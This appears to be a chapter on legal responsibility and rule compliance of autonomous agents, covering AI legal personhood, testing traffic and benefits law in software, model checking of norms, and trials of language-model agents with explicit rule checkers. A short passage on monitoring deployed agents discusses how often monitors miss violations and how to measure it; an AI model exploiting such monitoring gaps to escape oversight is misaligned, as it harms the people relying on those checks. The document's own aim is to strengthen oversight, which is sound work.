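All these rules place liability on people and organisations. The legal philosopher Jaap Hage argued in *Theoretical foundations for the responsibility of autonomous agents* (2017) that autonomous agents could, in principle, be held responsible themselves. Human actions, like a program's, have causes, which lie in the brain and the surroundings, yet we treat people as agents who act intentionally and answer for what they do. In Hage's view, we attribute this status to people and could attribute it to programs as well, though whether we should is a separate, practical question.

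The argument is more plausible because a company can legally own property, sign contracts and pay damages, even though it has no mind of its own.

One objection to the analogy is that blame is appropriate because a person can understand why an act was wrong and regret it, and a warehouse robot can do neither. Hage can answer that courts already hold companies liable without asking whether they feel regret. This answer works for compensation but is less convincing for moral blame.

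In 2017, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the more practical objection that people could use artificial legal persons to avoid their own liability. Suppose the contractor could register each robot as a legal person with €1,000 in its account. If the technician's injury costs €40,000, he could recover only €1,000 from the robot, and the contractor would keep the profits from the robot's work.

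Legislators could require insurance for each robot, but somebody would have to pay the premiums. If the contractor pays them, the law could just as well make the contractor liable and require it to take out insurance. The contractor can also retrain or withdraw the robot.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine a special legal status for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

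These objections do not refute Hage's claim that such responsibility is possible, since they mostly concern whether it would be useful. It might become useful if an agent controlled substantial assets and nobody could identify its owner or operator. The technician, however, can identify the contractor, the warehouse company and the manufacturers, and they can pay him.

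## Testing before release and the research agenda

Compensation comes too late to save the technician's foot. The 2018 proposal for self-driving cars also contained a programme for finding mistakes earlier, in four steps:

1. Test whether the law is suitable for modelling and for applying to the machine.
2. Model the relevant rules in the control software.
3. Test that software in a virtual environment that covers all possible situations.
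4. Monitor the machine's actual behaviour and intervene if necessary.

The same steps make sense for a purchasing program or a benefits system.

### Testing the law itself

The first step had a precedent in TRACS, a prototype from the University of Amsterdam. Its makers originally intended it to teach traffic law. The Dutch road-safety foundation that supported the work also had to test new versions of the law for the transport ministry, and looking for faults in the law soon became the main interest. Den Haan and Breuker (1992) described the prototype in *TRACS* when they demonstrated it to the foundation and the ministry.

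COHUBICOL's *Traffic Regulation Application and Comparison System (TRACS)* (2022), part of a research project on computational law, describes a prototype that covered two paragraphs of the Dutch traffic regulations of 1990. An expert entered a traffic situation by hand, and the program looked for articles whose conditions matched it. If two articles conflicted, the more specific one prevailed. The program then reported whether anybody was breaking a rule, and people compared the answer with what the legislator had intended. Two paragraphs were enough to reveal errors. In one fairly simple case, following the text led to the wrong result for two of the three road users.

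Such a result can come from a fault in the law or from the way the program reads it. Dutch drivers must keep to the right "as much as possible", and a program that took this literally would drive along the kerb. A lawyer would blame the program, because the phrase means as far to the right as is reasonable in the traffic. TRACS ignored vague terms and related legal principles, so, as COHUBICOL warns, it could report a fault in a draft law that had none. A lawyer therefore had to check its findings. The ministry found the demonstration convincing, but its policy changed and nobody built an operational system. The group was still writing about how to check the intended effects of draft rules in *Drafting and validating regulations* (2000).

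Traffic law is easier to model than most law. In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, Prakken found the Dutch rules mostly precise, modest in number and fairly stable. The law also includes rules for resolving many of its conflicts. For example, temporary signs take priority over permanent ones, and the lowest of several conflicting speed limits applies.

The main difficulty is a general ban on causing danger or impeding traffic. Prakken mentions a self-driving Google car that the Californian police stopped for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Google had capped its speed at 25 mph for safety, and a long queue had formed behind it. The car was within the speed limit, but in Prakken's view it would have violated the general ban under Dutch law.

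In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) wrote that no research had yet produced a consistent set of machine-readable traffic rules for a given driving environment, and they proposed a method for writing one. Cruz-Filipe and Vistrup (2024) built *færdXel*, a tool that lets legal professionals follow a program's reasoning about Danish traffic law, and reported that a preliminary evaluation was promising.

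These projects show that programmers can model parts of traffic law, but not that two teams would produce the same model. To test this, five pairs, each with one lawyer and one programmer, could separately formalise the same chapter and run their versions on 200 cases that courts have already decided. Wherever the versions give different results, the legislator has to redraft the text or leave the question to a person.

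### Putting the rules into control software

The Dutch data exchange has gone furthest with the second step, since its software applies formal rules to real transactions. The Logical English system applied formal driving rules to simulated cars at two junctions, but neither system controls a physical machine.

The weak point is the connection between the rules and their surroundings. This includes deciding what technical events count as under the rules, which van Binsbergen and colleagues leave to programmers.

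Prakken also argues that an autonomous machine's behaviour should be guided by legal rules rather than governed by them. For example, a driver may sensibly pass a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden, if nothing is coming the other way. Control software that allows this has to weigh the rule against other considerations, so nobody can predict the car's behaviour from the rules alone.

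Researchers could test how much control the rules provide by connecting the same rule file to two controllers, one written by hand and one trained on data, and then changing a single rule. If both controllers change their behaviour as the rule's author predicted, and in no other way, people can steer both kinds by editing the rules. If only the hand-written controller does, this method of control works only for conventional programs.

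### Searching for a counterexample

The third step requires running every possible situation, which no simulator can do. Bounded model checking comes closer by using a model with a limited number of states. A programmer translates the rules into this model and writes down a property that should always hold. Software then checks every sequence of events up to a chosen length for violations of that property.

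Suppose that when someone applies for a benefit, an official has a duty to decide, but can do so only if the file contains a recent bank statement.

| State | Recent statement in the file | Duty to decide | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | None | Someone applies (to state 1) |
| 1 | No | Open | The applicant sends a statement (to state 2) |
| 2 | Yes | Open | The official decides (to state 3), or the statement becomes too old (to state 1) |
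| 3 | Yes | Ended | The case stays closed |

The property is that no duty stays open for ever. In linear temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic, it reads:

G(D → F ¬D)

D means that the duty is open, G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". A search limited to two events finds no problem, but with three events the software finds the path 0, 1, 2, 1, which returns to state 1. The applicant could keep sending statements that become too old before anyone decides, and the duty would never end, although nobody has done anything forbidden.

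The agency can fix this by counting a statement if it was recent when it arrived. This removes the arrow from state 2 back to state 1, and the property then holds. Searching paths of four events is enough to show this, because any path of that length through four states must visit one of them twice.

The table is based on the assumption that something always happens next. If the model allows the official to leave the file untouched, the software will report that as another endless duty. In that case the rules are fine and the official is breaking them, so somebody has to read each counterexample before changing the law.

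Van Binsbergen and colleagues report that nuXmv, an existing model checker, can verify properties like this one when eFLINT is translated into its input language. The translation needs finite domains, meaning a limited set of possible values for each fact. If incomes can be any number and new applicants can always arrive, there are infinitely many states and the search can never finish. A programmer who allows only two applicants and three incomes (below, at and above the limit) would miss a fault that appears only with a third applicant.

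The facts must also be complete. A running case system can request a missing fact from an official, but a model checker cannot, and it treats the fact as false. Model checking can therefore miss errors that arise because a fact is unknown. Programmers can add these restrictions in a separate extension, so that they test the same specification that the agency later uses.

A search that finds no violations can also be misleading. Esterhuyse and colleagues looked for a way to violate a duty while taking only permitted actions, using their ten-step deadline for notifying a dataset's controller. Their first search, through as many as 1,000 states, found none because no action in the model moved the clock forward, so no deadline could pass. When they let time advance with each state, they found counterexamples, including one in which Dan opened the X-rays and still had not told Amy at time 11.

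They have not yet compared this kind of search with other tools. Research on contracts is a little further along, because Parvizimosaed, Sharifi and colleagues tried their method on two contracts modelled on real ones.

### Simulation and admission tests

A simulation of a car can include a dirty camera and a cyclist who changes her mind, details that a model with four states leaves out. But it shows only what happens in the situations somebody runs, so its coverage is incomplete.

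The 2018 proposal called for millions of generated traffic situations. If software handles three million randomly chosen situations without a mistake, a tester can be about 95% confident that it makes fewer than one mistake per million. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each met 1,000 such situations a day could still make almost 100 mistakes a day. The calculation assumes that the generated situations resemble real traffic.

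Governments could test the rules themselves by simulation, applying a draft tax law to invented citizens to see who would pay more. Van Binsbergen and colleagues think eFLINT could support this, but have not demonstrated it.

An admission test adds a decision about whether the machine may be used, but that decision covers only the tested version. According to the 2018 proposal, a half-hour driving test would probably not reveal much about a car's algorithms, and the car may go on learning every day. Once it learns something new, it is no longer the version that passed. The authority can forbid learning between tests, or allow it while a fixed and separately certified checker limits what the car does. Only forbidding learning keeps the test results valid for the car's driving skill.

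An update to explicit rules is easier to approve for release than a retrained model, because nobody can list the cases that a retrained model will treat differently. Software for change-impact analysis can produce such a list for two versions of a policy, and van Binsbergen and colleagues suggest that languages for norms would benefit from this kind of analysis. If a municipality raises an income limit from €1,574 to €1,650, only people with incomes between those amounts are affected, and a lawyer can check a few of their cases.

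Researchers could compare the methods by planting 50 known faults in a specification, such as a missing exception or a deadline counted from the wrong day. One team would use model checking, another simulation, and a third test cases from lawyers. An admission test would be likely to let through the faults that all three teams miss.

### Monitoring after release

Monitors and gates already carry out part of the fourth step for language-model agents, but an organisation rarely knows how many violations its monitor misses. It could estimate this by planting harmless violations, as airports do when they send inspectors through security with dummy weapons. A warehouse might have staff drive a robot into an empty closed zone at 100 random times and record how often and how quickly somebody responds. If the monitor caught 92 of the entries, its true detection rate would probably lie between 85%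 and 96%. The warehouse also needs the detection rate to set its fines.

### Ten guidelines and a self-assessment

In 2009 Guido Boella, Gabriella Pigozzi and Leendert van der Torre published ten guidelines for using normative multi-agent systems in computer science. Van Doesburg and van Engers applied them in 2020 to Calculemus-FLINT, their own method for turning legal texts into frames:

| Guideline | Their assessment |
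|---|---|
| 1. Define the kind of normative multi-agent system | Met |
| 2. Explain why norms are soft constraints that need special analysis | Met |
| 3. Explain why and how norms can change while the system runs | Met; norms and their sources carry dates |
| 4. Discuss norms as a mechanism in a game between agents | Not met |
| 5. Clarify the role of norms in the system | Partly met |
| 6. Relate norms to legal, social or moral literature | Met |
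| 7. Use norms to resolve dilemmas and regulate interaction | Met for dilemmas, not for coordination |
| 8. Distinguish norms from obligations, prohibitions and permissions | Met |
| 9. Use the paradoxes of deontic logic only as illustrations | Met |
| 10. Relate rules of conduct to rules that create legal facts | Met |

The gaps all arose because the method had no functions for choosing goals, planning how to reach them or judging whether they had been reached. Researchers need agents with these functions to study norms as part of a game. Without them, the method could show that an official had a duty to decide but not whether she would do so. The normative advisors of 2024 closed part of this gap by connecting eFLINT to agents with goals and plans.

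Some of the passes seem too lenient. Van Doesburg and van Engers claim to handle Chisholm's puzzle about Jones and his neighbours by describing norms as acts with preconditions. But the puzzle includes a duty not to tell the neighbours he is coming, which FLINT cannot express. The contradiction may disappear partly because this duty is left out.

They also proposed a new list of ten items, in which they ask designers to describe their methods for interpreting sources, resolving disputes, choosing goals, planning, acting in the physical world, evaluating actions and changing the rules. A designer could meet every item on either list without measuring whether the system reduces violations.

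### How the research agenda has changed

At the 2012 Dagstuhl seminar, which Andrighetto and colleagues documented, one working group was still comparing definitions of a normative multi-agent system. Another asked how expressive a language for norms could be before checking and monitoring the norms took too much computation. A third wanted to simulate how norms emerge and change in a society.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues' 2026 plans seem more focused on software development. Besides a way to rank permissions and prohibitions, they want one shared text for lawyers and programmers to work on. They also plan to experiment with generative AI in drafting, and suggest that clocks and probabilities could make their language more expressive. The faster interpreter has partly answered the question about computation for that language.

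The earlier interest in how societies form norms has largely disappeared from these plans. That is understandable for people building a language, but it leaves open where the rules should come from when there is no statute to translate.

### Choosing values where the law is silent

Suppose a municipality can run its benefits program at two settings, and the law does not prescribe either. Per 1,000 applications, they produce these mistakes:

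| Setting | People wrongly refused | People wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 10 |
| Lenient | 10 | 40 |

A programmer who wants as few mistakes as possible will choose the strict setting, which makes 40 mistakes instead of 50. This choice treats a wrong refusal as no worse than a wrong payment, and no better. Anyone who thinks a wrong refusal is more than one and a half times as bad should prefer the lenient setting. Testing the software cannot settle how much worse one mistake is than the other. An elected council, unlike the supplier, has a special right to decide that, and it can vote on this table without reading any code.

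The council still needs to hear from people whose applications were refused. They are unlikely to have an opinion on a formal rule, but they can say whether a particular applicant should get the money and which questions were missing from the form. Lawyers can turn those answers into proposed rules and test cases. The municipality should pay participants for their time, since people short of money can rarely afford to attend meetings unpaid. It should also publish its reasons when it rejects a proposal.

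*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* presents N-Check, a software tool that looks for faults in how rules are formed when ethicists, lawyers, regulators and users write them for systems in fields such as transport and healthcare. This kind of checking can reveal that no behaviour would satisfy two rules at once, for example if patients want a care robot never to record them and doctors want a record of every fall. It cannot determine who should give way, a limit that the Jiminy advisor also has.

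### A trial with and without explicit norms

The case for explicit norms depends on comparing systems that have them with systems that don't. The NOMOS tests made part of this comparison by running the same agent with and without a gate, but they measured the agent's violations, not whether officials could find its mistakes.

A fuller trial could use applications for tax remission. It would randomly assign officials to two groups that work with the same language-model agent and the same written policy. In one group, the agent would have the policy only in its prompt, and officials would see its reasons and an ordinary log. In the other, a checker would also apply a norm specification, and officials could read and change the rules. Before the trial, lawyers who had no part in writing the specification would agree on the correct outcome of every case.

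| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Violations | Unlawful decisions, missed deadlines and valid applications refused |
| Cost | Hours that lawyers, programmers and officials spend, including on updates |
| Finding errors | The share of planted errors that officials find, their false alarms and the time they take |
| Correcting errors | The time until all affected cases are right, and any new errors the correction causes |

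The trial should last through at least one change in the law, because keeping a specification up to date may take more work than writing it.

If 4% of decisions break a rule without the specification and 2% with it, researchers need about 1,140 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They need more if officials differ widely in how well they work.

The planted errors should include wrong facts, such as a merged record, and an unlawful rule, such as the income averaging in Robodebt. If officials with the specification find the unlawful rule more often, and can get it changed, explicit norms give them control that a prompt and a log do not. If they trust the checker and find the unlawful rule less often, fewer recorded violations would be a poor reason to adopt the system.
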